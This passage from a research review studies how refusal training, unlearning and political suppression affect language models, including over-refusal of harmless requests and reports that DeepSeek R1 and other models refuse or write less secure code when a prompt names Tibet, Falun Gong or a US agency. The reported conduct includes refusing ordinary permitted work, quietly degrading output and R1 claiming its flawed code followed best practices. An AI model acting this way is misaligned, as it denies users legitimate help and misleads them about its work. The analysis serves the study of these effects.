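The gains are not good evidence that SafeChain improves reasoning. R1-7B gained 24 points on HumanEval after SafeChain training, but it gained 23 after WJ-40K training, so the reasoning traces cannot explain the gain. Both datasets may have fixed a formatting problem in its code. R1-8B's gain on AIME is larger than chance would usually produce, but it amounts to eight problems, and R1-7B lost two. SafeChain's effect on mathematics was otherwise small and mostly negative, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results for the DeepSeek model.

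Comparing the models trained on each set is more informative than comparing them with the original models, because the two sets contain the same requests. On LiveCodeBench, a test of harder programming problems, both models lost more than 20 points after training on WJ-40K and none after training on SafeChain. WJ-40K's answers, which lack reasoning traces, therefore did far more damage than SafeChain's, which include them, even though more than half of the requests were harmless. The cause could be the missing traces or the change in which model wrote the answers, since WJ-40K's came from GPT-3.5, which writes very differently from a DeepSeek model, and SafeChain's came from R1-70B.

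SafeChain was also much less effective at making the models safe. R1-7B replied safely to 53.4 percent of the harmful requests in StrongReject after SafeChain training and 95.2 percent after WJ-40K training. Some of SafeChain's advantage in reasoning may come from changing the models less.

### Dose and mixing

Thirty scripted answers about Taiwan cost a 7B model at most a few points, while a thousand refusals cost s1.1-7B most of its measured ability. The two models are close relatives: both are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with training on about 1,000 worked solutions. The experiments differ in these respects:

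| | Taiwan experiment | DirectRefusal on s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression examples | 30 | 1,000 |
| Worked solutions in the same training | 1,000 | 0 |
| Suppression examples as a share of all examples | 2.9% | 100% |
| Suppression examples seen over five passes | 150 | 5,000 |
| Subject | Taiwan | Harmful requests of many kinds |
| Reasoning trace in the examples | Empty | One fixed sentence |
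| When suppression took place | During reasoning training | After reasoning training |
| MATH500 without and with suppression | 84.6, 81.2 | 81.4, 10.2 |

The difference in dose is even larger when measured in tokens. If a worked solution averages 4,000 tokens and a scripted answer averages 150, the Taiwan answers made up 0.1 percent of the training text.

The number of refusal examples affects reasoning even when the training data has no worked solutions to counteract them. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 DirectRefusal examples, and its accuracy fell from 56.6 percent with 100 examples to 16.4 percent with 600. Ten examples were enough to raise the average share of safe replies from 38.3 to 89.3 percent. Similarly, ten scripted answers were enough to make Naseh and colleagues' model censor most questions about Taiwan. Stopping at ten examples might avoid much of the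 damage, but Xie and colleagues report no reasoning scores for the model trained on ten.

Training on many harmful requests without traces does not always cause a large loss. The WJ-40K set contains 17,888 harmful requests with safe answers and no traces, about 18 times as many as DirectRefusal, yet R1-7B lost only 4 points on MATH500 after training on it. The model also kept practicing how to answer harmless requests, which were included in the set, and the learning rate was a fifth of the one used for DirectRefusal. Twist and colleagues found that higher learning rates made traces disappear faster, so the lower rate may explain part of the difference.

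No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The most useful next test would train s1.1-7B on 30 and on 1,000 refusals about a single subject, each with and without worked solutions, all at the same learning rate. Existing results suggest the worked solutions would matter most, because training on them penalises giving the short reply to every prompt.

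## How refusals and lost knowledge spread to similar subjects

Training a model on a set of refusals teaches it which questions to decline, but not which similar questions it should still answer. For example, training a model on thirty scripted answers about Taiwan also made it censor some questions on other sensitive topics. The model can learn to react to anything the refused questions have in common, including harmless words and sentence forms. If many of them have the form "Is Taiwan a country?", training on refusals alone lowers the loss equally well whether the model reacts to the name or to the form. A model that reacts to the form may also decline to say whether Kosovo is a country.

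### Harmless words that trigger refusals

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". A programmer who asks this wants to stop a running program written in the language Python. But the question contains the phrase "how to kill a python", so a model trained to refuse violent requests may refuse it too, which is called over-refusal.

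Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90 percent of harmful requests, but their refusal rate on harmless requests that looked harmful rose above 20 percent. The researchers also tracked how likely the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was to refuse a question about how hurricanes form during training. The probability reached about 10 percent in the early and middle stages, although nothing in the question looks harmful.

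In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (March 2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to keep only its harmless content, which they call a refusal trigger. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They also had GPT-4o reword each trigger three times, moving further from the original each time. The last version of the cabinet request asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

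They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals someone had previously removed. One run used only harmful requests with refusals. Another also included ordinary examples, with a weight of 0.2 on the refusals and 0.8 on the ordinary examples. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused:

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals weighted 0.2 |
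|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Reworded, same content | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| One detail dropped | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Several details dropped | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

After training on refusals alone, the model refused nearly every request in this set, however far the wording was from the training data. Adding ordinary examples to the training helped it distinguish the requests, and it refused less often as the wording moved further from the training data. It still refused almost half of the most distant versions.

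### Why 248 examples worked better than 22,000

Xue and colleagues next compared two sets of harmless examples to mix with the refusals. One was about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The other was 248 examples built from the refusal triggers, each with a helpful answer. They tested the Llama model and a similarly uncensored Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of harmless request. The figures are again refusal rates in percent:

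| Harmless requests | Llama: before | Alpaca | Matched | Qwen: before | Alpaca | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (Koala) | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 | 3.33 | 43.33 | 15 |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10 | 96 | 56 | 6 | 90 | 75 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 | 0 | 30.4 | 0 |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 0 | 74.1 | 0.8 |
| Harmless but alarming (OR-Bench-Hard) | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 | 10.39 | 99.55 | 51.55 |

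The matched examples gave lower refusal rates than Alpaca on every test, with about one ninetieth as many examples. They worked better because they closely resembled the refused requests. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless set from triggers with one detail dropped, the Llama model refused 54.56 percent of the Koala requests. With several details dropped, it refused 60.34 percent. Both rates are about as high as with Alpaca.

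The matched examples did not eliminate over-refusal. The Llama model still refused 56 percent of the harmless JailbreakBench requests, up from 10 percent before training. It was also somewhat less safe than after training with Alpaca, complying with 8 percent of the harmful requests in one test rather than 1.4 percent.

The closest equivalent for a developer suppressing questions about Taiwan's status would be training examples that answer questions about Taiwan's rivers and Kosovo's status. No one has tested this, but the results suggest that a few hundred such examples would limit the spread better than thousands of unrelated chats.

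The Llama model trained with Alpaca refused nearly all of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which is surprising because Alpaca contains plenty of harmless instructions. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method can misjudge individual answers, but it detected no refusals on GSM8K before training, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the result.

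How far refusals spread depended on the training method. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, with the same Llama model and Alpaca data, the model refused none of the GSM8K math problems and only 2.1 percent of the database queries. It still refused 98.48 percent of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble forbidden requests. Supervised fine-tuning also caused severe over-refusal on such prompts, but unlike reinforcement learning, it made the model refuse math problems too.

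### How refusal training favours the wrong answer

Lu and colleagues explain the spread by how strongly a training step on one prompt affects the model's output on another. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores for prompt x with respect to its weights. They measure the size of K(x′, x) = J(x′)J(x)ᵀ divided by the size of K(x′, x′). When this ratio is large, a step that makes the model refuse x can also greatly change its response to x′.

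They computed this for the first token of the answer, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 alarming but harmless ones, and 25 ordinary ones. The harmful prompts stayed strongly linked to the alarming but harmless ones throughout training. However, the alarming but harmless prompts were more strongly linked to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another, so the measure doesn't simply track similarity of subject. The researchers tentatively attribute this stronger link to flaws from pretraining.

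In October 2026, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, added the answers to this account. Take a harmless request that looks harmful. Let h be the gradient of the loss on a helpful answer to it, r the gradient of the loss on a refusal, and s the average gradient of the harmful training examples, all of which have refusals as answers. By the first-order formula, one step of size η on those examples raises the log-probability of the refusal by about η(r · s) and that of the helpful answer by about η(h · s). The gap between them therefore changes by

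η(r · s − h · s).

The refusal becomes more likely relative to the helpful answer whenever r · s is larger than h · s, which can happen without any gradient conflict. If r · s is 8, h · s is 3 and η is 0.01, the step makes both answers more likely, but it raises the refusal's log-probability by 0.08 and the helpful answer's by only 0.03. Enough such steps could make the model refuse.

Chen and colleagues measured these gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the harmful examples' gradients were more similar to r than to h. They also resembled one another and lay mostly in a few directions. Refusals are repetitive, so their gradients add up, while the gradients of varied helpful answers partly cancel. A small number of refusals can therefore have a large combined effect.

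To test whether the measured similarity causes refusals of harmless requests, the researchers removed the shared refusal directions from the training gradients of harmless requests that look harmful, and left the other gradients unchanged. Llama-2-7B-Chat then answered 72 percent of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 66 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The change brought no improvement on PHTest, another set of such requests, where the model answered 90 percent, compared with 91. Lu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that similarity is a cause. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to separate harmful prompts from harmless but alarming ones before teaching it to refuse, it answered 71 percent of OR-Bench instead of 34 percent, with almost no loss of safety.

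A few shared directions in a model's internal representations may not explain every case. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) argues that over-refusal depends on the task and that no single direction can capture it.

Removing refusals in one domain can also change refusals in others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found this in an Amazon study, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, and the changes were larger where the models' internal representations of the domains were similar. The models' MMLU scores stayed fairly steady, but this is weak evidence that other skills survived, because the researchers chose checkpoints at which MMLU had fallen by less than 3 percent.

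### Erasing knowledge instead of refusing

A refusing model can still hold the facts it declines to give. Unlearning is training meant to remove the knowledge itself, and it threatens related skills more directly because neighbouring subjects share facts and concepts.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBench*, tested RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representations of a target subject while trying to preserve the others. After two models unlearned hazardous material, including biology and chemistry, their MMLU scores fell from 58.1 to 57.1 percent (Zephyr-7B) and from 68.2 to 67.1 percent (Mixtral-8x7B).

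Jiang and colleagues describe this as a loss on science-intensive work, but MMLU also covers other subjects, and they report no separate science score. On the full test, each loss would be about two standard errors or slightly less. Biology scores could also have fallen much more than the overall score. MMLU's two biology subjects have 454 of its 14,042 questions, so a 10-point drop in biology alone would lower the overall score by 0.3 points.

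The same experiment shows that unlearning can have little effect on part of its target. After unlearning, Mixtral gave harmful answers to 57 percent of dangerous biology requests, down from 79 percent. The rate for chemistry barely fell, from 67.0 to 65.8 percent.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi reported a better-controlled experiment in which they trained language models from scratch, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

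The control model was trained on the same filtered text without these suppression steps, so the difference between the two models measures the effect of suppression separately from that of the missing documents. The next table gives that difference as the increase in average loss per token. For questions, the loss covers only the tokens of the correct answer.

| Model size | General web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
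|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.52 | +2.55 |
| 224M | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.43 | +2.95 |
| 521M | +0.06 | +0.16 | +0.30 | +3.42 |
| 1,030M | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.15 | +2.82 |

The medical questions came from separate tests, so the damage went beyond the suppressed documents. In the largest model, the loss increase of 2.82 means the probability of each token in a correct medical answer fell by a factor of about 17 on average. The factor was only 1.16 for biology and 1.14 for general questions.

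The control also shows that about three quarters of the damage to biology came from leaving documents out. The largest suppressed model's biology loss was 0.59 higher than that of a model trained on all the text, and filtering alone had raised it by 0.44.

Spillover into biology seems to shrink as models grow, but the evidence is limited. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression in the largest model and trained each model only once. Their largest model also had only about a billion weights, far fewer than the models people use every day.

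Biology suffered much more when ordinary training and suppression shared running averages of past gradients, which Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate. In a 113M model, loss on biology papers was 0.57 higher than in a model trained on all the text when the averages were separate, and 25.60 higher when they were shared. Loss on general text was almost identical either way, so a developer who checked only that would not have noticed that the model had almost completely lost its ability to predict text in a neighbouring subject.

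### Harm at different distances

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the damage from unlearning at many distances instead of sorting subjects into "forget" and "keep". They started with 584 topics from a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For each topic, they ranked about a thousand Wikipedia articles by similarity and had a language model write five multiple-choice questions on each article. After filtering, they had 352,961 questions. The harm at distance x is the average drop in accuracy on articles at that distance:

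harm(x) = average of [accuracy before − accuracy after].

In tests of eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, every method did the most damage near the target, and the damage generally faded as subjects became less related to it. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target, while TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same unlearned models with MMLU had reported only minimal losses.

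The curves looked nearly the same in three other models, so the spread depends more on the unlearning method than on the model. Rinberg and colleagues did not train a control on neutral material, but the shape of a curve partly makes up for this. Loss that is as large for distant subjects as for close ones probably comes from general damage during training, while the extra loss near the target comes from the subject itself.

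Accuracy fell much more on the original weapons questions than on the most closely related questions. The unlearning methods seem to have suppressed particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. After unlearning, a model can therefore fail the test used to train it while keeping much of the dangerous knowledge and losing some harmless knowledge of related subjects.

Distance between subjects is also hard to define. In the Wikipedia ranking, the closest article to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, is about an album called *Agent Orange*, and the seventh closest is about the colour orange. Those articles share words with the target but not its subject. Shared words may matter most for the spread of refusals, as when a model refuses to explain how to "kill a python process", while shared concepts should matter more for the spread of lost knowledge.

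Suppressing a subject poses the greatest risk to answers about harmless subjects just outside it, because questions about them closely resemble the suppressed ones but need the opposite response. In ordinary training, by contrast, very similar tasks often interfere little with each other. The harm from suppression usually decreases as subjects become less similar, but poor training can keep it high even for unrelated ones, as with the refusals of GSM8K math problems.

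### Unwilling or unable

Xue and colleagues report no accuracy for the Llama model that refused nearly all GSM8K questions, so we can't tell from their experiment whether it could still do the arithmetic. Tests mark refusals as wrong answers, so the model would seem to have lost its mathematical skill even if it hadn't.

Other results suggest that over-refusal is mainly a loss of willingness. Lu and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the model's probabilities for the answer letters, so a refusal could not lower the score. Separating the two kinds of prompt before refusal training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average compliance on five sets of harmless but alarming requests from 71 to 89 percent, while MMLU went from 71 to 70 percent. Chen and colleagues raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard requests that Llama-2-13B-Chat answered from 20 to 73 percent, and its MMLU score changed by 0.05 points. If the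 refusals had come with a large loss of general skill, MMLU scores should have risen noticeably when refusals fell this much.

These tests don't measure skill on the refused requests. Jiang and colleagues came closer by asking five models whether they had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about the scientific terms in dangerous requests. When a model had responded safely to a dangerous request, it usually answered yes. But these self-reports can be wrong, so this is only modest evidence.

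*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) tries to reduce over-refusal by changing only how the model selects each token. The model's weights stay the same, so this approach can produce a good answer only if the model already has the skill to write one.

The damage in Glarou and Jaggi's models looks more like lost ability. They retrained the suppressed 521M model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on all the data, but its loss on medical questions was still 2.32 higher. The control without suppression, retrained to the same point, was also worse than the model trained on all the data, but by only 1.54.

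## What happens when a suppressed subject is mentioned in an unrelated task

A programmer in Tibet may ask a censored model for help with a payment page and mention Tibet in the prompt. The model may have learned to treat that word as sensitive, so it might write worse code even though the question isn't about Tibet.

In the best-known test of this, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike had DeepSeek's R1 write code. The code was vulnerable 19 percent of the time when the prompt named no customer or place, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

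### The CrowdStrike experiment

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They kept the tasks the same and changed only the system prompt, a standing instruction given to the model before the user's request. The prompt described the model as a code-generating assistant, and most versions added a customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". The published list of phrases fits 121 versions: 12 kinds of customer combined with 9 places or groups (each counting "none" as an option), plus 13 named organisations. R1 answered each task five times under each version, which makes 30,250 answers. Several other models received the same prompts.

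A language model graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person also graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. The researchers ran R1 from its published weights, so no outside filter could have interfered.

In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a PHP program to process PayPal payments. When the request named no customer, R1 wrote a secure program. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, yet wrote that the program followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up with a longer prompt full of sensitive terms, R1 built a working website for Uyghurs with no login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repeat of this test produced severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club had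 milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no counts for that comparison.

### How strong the Tibet result is

The rise from 19 to 27.2 percent means about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. That is a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%".

Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers. If the baseline is also a single version, the standard error of the difference is

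√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The rise is then 2.2 standard errors (z = 2.2), and chance alone would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about 3 percent of the time. If the company averaged many versions to get its baseline, z could be close to 3.

This calculation treats the 250 answers as independent, but they are five attempts at each of 50 tasks. The Tibet version had about 20 more vulnerable answers than the baseline. Four tasks that went from secure on all five attempts to vulnerable on all five would account for this difference, and four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. If 20 different tasks had each produced one more vulnerable answer, and none had produced fewer, chance would be very unlikely to explain the result. We can't tell these cases apart without results for each task.

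There were also 120 versions to compare with the baseline, and about three would differ from it by this much even if none of the added phrases had any effect. Correcting for all 120 would be too strict, because Tibet was an obvious candidate from the start. But Tibet appeared in 12 versions, and the company published a rate for only one of them. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected the company of picking a particularly striking result. If it chose the worst of the 12, a rise this large could occur by chance as much as 16 percent of the time.

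CrowdStrike already has the data to settle this. The 12 Tibet versions produced 3,000 answers in total, as did the 12 versions that named no place. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 1 point before allowing for repeated tasks, so a real rise as small as 4 points should be visible.

Some of the 8.2 points may have nothing to do with Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a Washington Post report on the same research, published two months earlier, which gives rates for industrial control systems:

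| Customer in the prompt | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

The 22.8 percent figure is exactly 57 answers out of 250, which suggests that it comes from the single version that names no place. If so, mentioning an industrial control system accounts for nearly half of the rise, and adding Tibet contributes only 4.4 points, or 1.1 standard errors. If the figure is an average over all nine places and groups, Tibet could have contributed more.

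CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code. It doesn't report the statistical test, p-values, confidence intervals or any correction for multiple comparisons. It also doesn't say which grades on the five-point scale counted as vulnerable, or how it handled the repeated tasks. Readers therefore can't check the claim, though it may well be right, since the company could have based it on many more answers than the Tibet example.

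### Refusals after a finished plan

The refusals are much stronger evidence that a passing mention can do harm. R1 refused 45 percent of coding requests for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. Even with 250 requests, the standard error of that rate is about 3 percentage points.

R1 often planned the program in detail before refusing to write it. In some reasoning traces, it wrote that "Falun Gong is a sensitive group" and that helping might break a policy, then turned to the technical side. The plans frequently included system requirements and pieces of code, but the final answer was a one-sentence apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal had to come from the model's weights.

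When R1 censors a direct question, by contrast, it usually leaves the trace empty. After Naseh and colleagues started the trace for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary, R1 reasoned and answered 97.86 percent of the 10,030 questions it had censored. Reasoning therefore makes a refusal less likely on direct questions, but not impossible, since in 202 cases R1 reasoned at length and still ended with a refusal or a set statement.

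R1 could still plan a program, since it had just planned one in detail. The mention of Falun Gong made it less willing to help, which harms users more than the extra flaws do. Suppose the mention had no effect on the quality of the code R1 did write. At the baseline rate, 100 requests would produce 81 secure programs. With 45 refusals, they would produce only about 45 (0.55 × 81), a loss of 36, compared with eight in the Tibet example.

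Refusals also make quality harder to measure. R1 refused 61 percent of requests for the Islamic State, according to the report that Slashdot quotes. The researchers probably left these refusals out when they calculated that 42.1 percent of the programs were vulnerable, because no whole number out of 250 gives that rate. Forty vulnerable programs among 95 answers would give it. Even with so few answers, the gap from 22.8 percent is 3.4 standard errors. But the tasks R1 answered may not have been typical of the 50, which could explain some of the gap. The Tibet figure doesn't have this problem, because R1 refused outright only for Falun Gong and the Islamic State.

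### Summaries and translations of censored text

A sensitive subject does not always interfere with R1's work. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, translated into English by GPT-4o, and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. When they asked R1 to summarise these texts or translate them into another language, they found no sign of censorship.

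These texts contained far more sensitive material than a phrase such as "based in Tibet", so sensitive words alone are not enough to make R1 refuse. The coding prompts named a customer whom the model would be helping, whereas an article about a banned group can come from anyone. This difference may explain the refusals, since the concern in R1's traces was about assisting Falun Gong. The sensitive phrase in the coding prompts was also in the system prompt, where it applied to everything the model did.

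Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock statements but did not grade the quality of the work. A clumsy translation, or a summary that left out a massacre, could have passed. Their result is good evidence that R1 will process text that mentions censored subjects, but it doesn't show whether R1 processes that text as well as any other.

### What could make the code less secure

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify the cause, but it suggests a possible explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to follow those values may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, and that association may then have led to negative behaviour, in this case bad code. The company compares this to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave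 badly in general. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code.

The largest reported rise was for the Islamic State, which fits this explanation poorly because the group is hardly a special concern of Chinese censors. A model could learn that the group is dangerous from ordinary safety training or almost any news archive. The effect might therefore come from wariness about any threatening or disputed group, and political censorship would be only one source of that wariness.

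The other objection to blaming censorship training for the weaker code is that CrowdStrike found the same effects, often in a more extreme form, in the 70B version of R1. That model censors almost nothing by the strict definition Naseh and colleagues used, so if censorship training were the cause, it should have been less affected than the full R1. The objection is not decisive, because the model looks heavily censored by Perplexity's broader definition. A model trained on R1's answers could also have picked up R1's associations without its refusals.

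Another possible explanation is that programs connected with Tibet are rarer or of lower quality in R1's training data than programs from the United States. Consistent with this, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* notes that R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers. If this explanation is right, Western models should show a similar pattern, because they learn from much of the same public code. CrowdStrike gave Western models the same prompts but published no Tibet rate for them.

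The extra phrase may also distract the model. A Slashdot commenter proposed that R1 wastes part of its reasoning working out what Falun Gong has to do with a to-do list, and would do the same if the prompt mentioned the crew of a Monty Python film. Small changes in wording do affect code. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical component at a time from coding prompts and concluded that phrasing influences the security of open models' code. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) cites several studies in which superficial changes to a prompt altered a model's performance, including on security tasks. If distraction is the cause, "based in Bolivia" should do as much damage as "based in Tibet".

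Errors by the judge could also explain the difference. In the human check, it was wrong on about 9 percent of the answers. If those errors are equally common for every customer and in both directions, they shrink the measured difference, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8.2. They could create a difference only if the judge graded code that mentions Tibet more harshly, perhaps because a customer's name appears in a comment or page title. The human check can't rule this out because it covered only 85 answers, fewer than one for each version of the prompt.

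No one compared R1 with a version trained without the censorship. The Western models differ from R1 in their data, size and design, so comparing R1 with them can't isolate the effect of the censorship training. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from concern about insecure code. It published its list of phrases but not the 50 tasks, which makes an exact replication difficult.

### Tests on later models

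In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the US government, ran a similar test on four Chinese models and one American one. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares the code each model wrote when the task mentioned a US government agency with the code it wrote when the task didn't. With the mention, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by no more than 20 percent, Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and the score of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18 percent.

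The sample was small for so many conditions. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 runs across 27 versions of the system prompt, but refusals left only 1,016 that could be scored, an average of between seven and eight for each combination of model and version. The 130 percent figure also concerns the US government, which is a possible adversary of China but not a suppressed subject. For subjects that China does suppress, such as Taiwanese independence, the main report says that some models wrote noticeably more vulnerable code but gives no figures.

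The test was better designed to study refusals. Researchers wrote requests from US agencies about China and matched most of them with similar requests about Russia. For example, one request was for a tool to detect Chinese hackers, and its match was for a tool to detect Russian hackers. A model that refuses military or intelligence work in general should refuse both. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused every China version and accepted every Russia version. That can't be quite right, because the highest average refusal rate in the report's chart of China-related tasks is 80 percent. A large difference between the two refusal rates would still show that these refusals depend on whether the request is about China and not on the type of work.

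Kimi K2.5 refused politically sensitive requests, citing Chinese law, but its code got no worse when its work appeared to be for the US government. A model can therefore learn to refuse without learning to write worse code for customers that Beijing might oppose. The appendix shows DeepSeek V4-Pro refusing a request related to Falun Gong. The refusal began in the reasoning trace, where the model wrote that it was "better to decline", whereas R1's traces had often ended with a plan to help.

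Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It recommends banning Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure, and it promotes its own ability to evaluate foreign models.

Hirundo, a company that sells altered versions of Chinese models, came closest to making the missing comparison in October 2026. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports a test of Qwen3-Coder and a copy from which Hirundo had removed the political alignment. Both models built the same web service, where users log in and store a secret, and only the customer's name changed. The researchers attacked each running program with ready-made exploits, which avoids relying on a judge that could be biased.

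The original model's programs for a US defense contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than its programs for a Chinese one. Its programs for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to leak every user's secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, programs for the US contractor were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer. All three gaps disappeared in the altered model, which still built working programs as often as the original on ten other coding tasks.

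This is the best evidence so far that political training can weaken code, but it is based on one web service and modest samples, with 190 programs per customer in the main test and 70 in the test with the security instruction. Whether 190 is enough depends on the share of programs that were hackable to begin with, since a 19 percent relative rise is 1.9 standard errors if that share was 50 percent and 3.1 if it was 70 percent. The three gaps also use different combinations of customer and flaw, so the most striking ones could have been chosen.

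A gap can also disappear by chance. With samples of 190, the standard error of the change in a gap between two models is about 7 points, so a real gap of several points could easily vanish in a second set of programs. Changing the weights to remove the political alignment might also have altered the model's sensitivity to customers' names in other ways. Luria would have a stronger case with a third copy that Hirundo had altered to the same extent on a subject unrelated to politics.

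### An experiment that would identify the cause

A researcher could remove the influence of existing web text by inventing two places, A and B, and fine-tuning two copies of one uncensored model on questions about both. The suppressed copy would learn to refuse questions about A and answer questions about B. The matched control would learn to answer both, from the same amount of training text. Neither training set would contain code. Other pairs of copies would swap A and B, and each kind of training would need several runs so that chance variation in one control couldn't decide the result.

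Every copy would then write programs for customers in A, in B and in no particular place. The researcher would count refusals separately, remove the customers' names and attack the programs with working exploits. The effect of suppression on code quality is

(flaws for A − flaws for B in the suppressed copy) − (flaws for A − flaws for B in the control).

With flaw rates near 20 percent, the standard error of this quantity is about 0.8/√n, where n is the number of programs for each combination of place and copy. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point effect, a study would need about 800 programs per combination. For a 4-point effect, it would need about 3,100. Using 800 different tasks once each would be better than using 50 tasks sixteen times each.

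Adding some real customers to the test, and grading the same programs with a language model, would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Suppression links a subject with bad behaviour | More flaws for A than for B, only in the suppressed copy |
| Web text links some places with poor code | No difference between A and B, but more flaws for Tibet in both copies |
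| The model is wary of dangerous groups | More flaws for the Islamic State in both copies |
| Irrelevant details distract the model | More flaws for A, B and Bolivia than for no place, in both copies |
| The judge is biased | A difference in the judge's grades but not in the attacks |

More than one of these explanations could be true. A model can learn to refuse a subject without learning anything bad about it, so a third copy, trained to describe A in hostile terms instead of refusing to discuss it, would more directly test the negative association that CrowdStrike proposes.

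An easier test could compare two existing models, R1 and Perplexity's uncensored version, R1-1776. If R1 wrote worse code when Tibet was mentioned, across all 12 kinds of customer, and R1-1776 did not, censorship would be a much more likely cause. If both models did, the refusals would probably not be the cause, although a hostile association with Tibet could have survived Perplexity's retraining.

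## Training a model to disparage or slant, and its wider effects

A model can favour a government's position on Taiwan and still answer questions about it. Disparagement training uses full-length answers, so the model is still trained to explain things while it learns a stance. It doesn't learn a short, apologetic refusal that it could give to any prompt.

The training signal also differs, because the words to which a model gives a low probability change its weights most. In the sentence "The island depends on exports and its leaders are corrupt", the model predicts most of the words fairly well, so much of the change comes from "corrupt". If the hostile answers are also false, many more of their words are improbable and the weights change more. A mild, mostly accurate slant should therefore do little harm to skills such as algebra, but training on falsehoods could do more.

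In Chinese models, slanted answers are already more common than refusals. Frank put 16 Chinese-language questions on politically sensitive subjects to each of nine open models, eight of them Chinese. The models refused 18 of the 144 questions. A judge model scored the other answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda), and seven of the nine models averaged 3.5 or more. The exceptions were GLM-4, a Chinese model, at 1.08 and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 1.83. The two newest Qwen models refused nothing outright, and all 32 of their answers scored 5. All nine models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings.

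A single AI judge gave these scores, and on a related task AI judges agreed with people only 54 to 57 percent of the time. But human reviewers also read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. They classed 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as propaganda, 78 percent of a small DeepSeek model's and none of GLM-4's. The newest Qwen models would appear uncensored on a test that only counted refusals.

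### Model spinning

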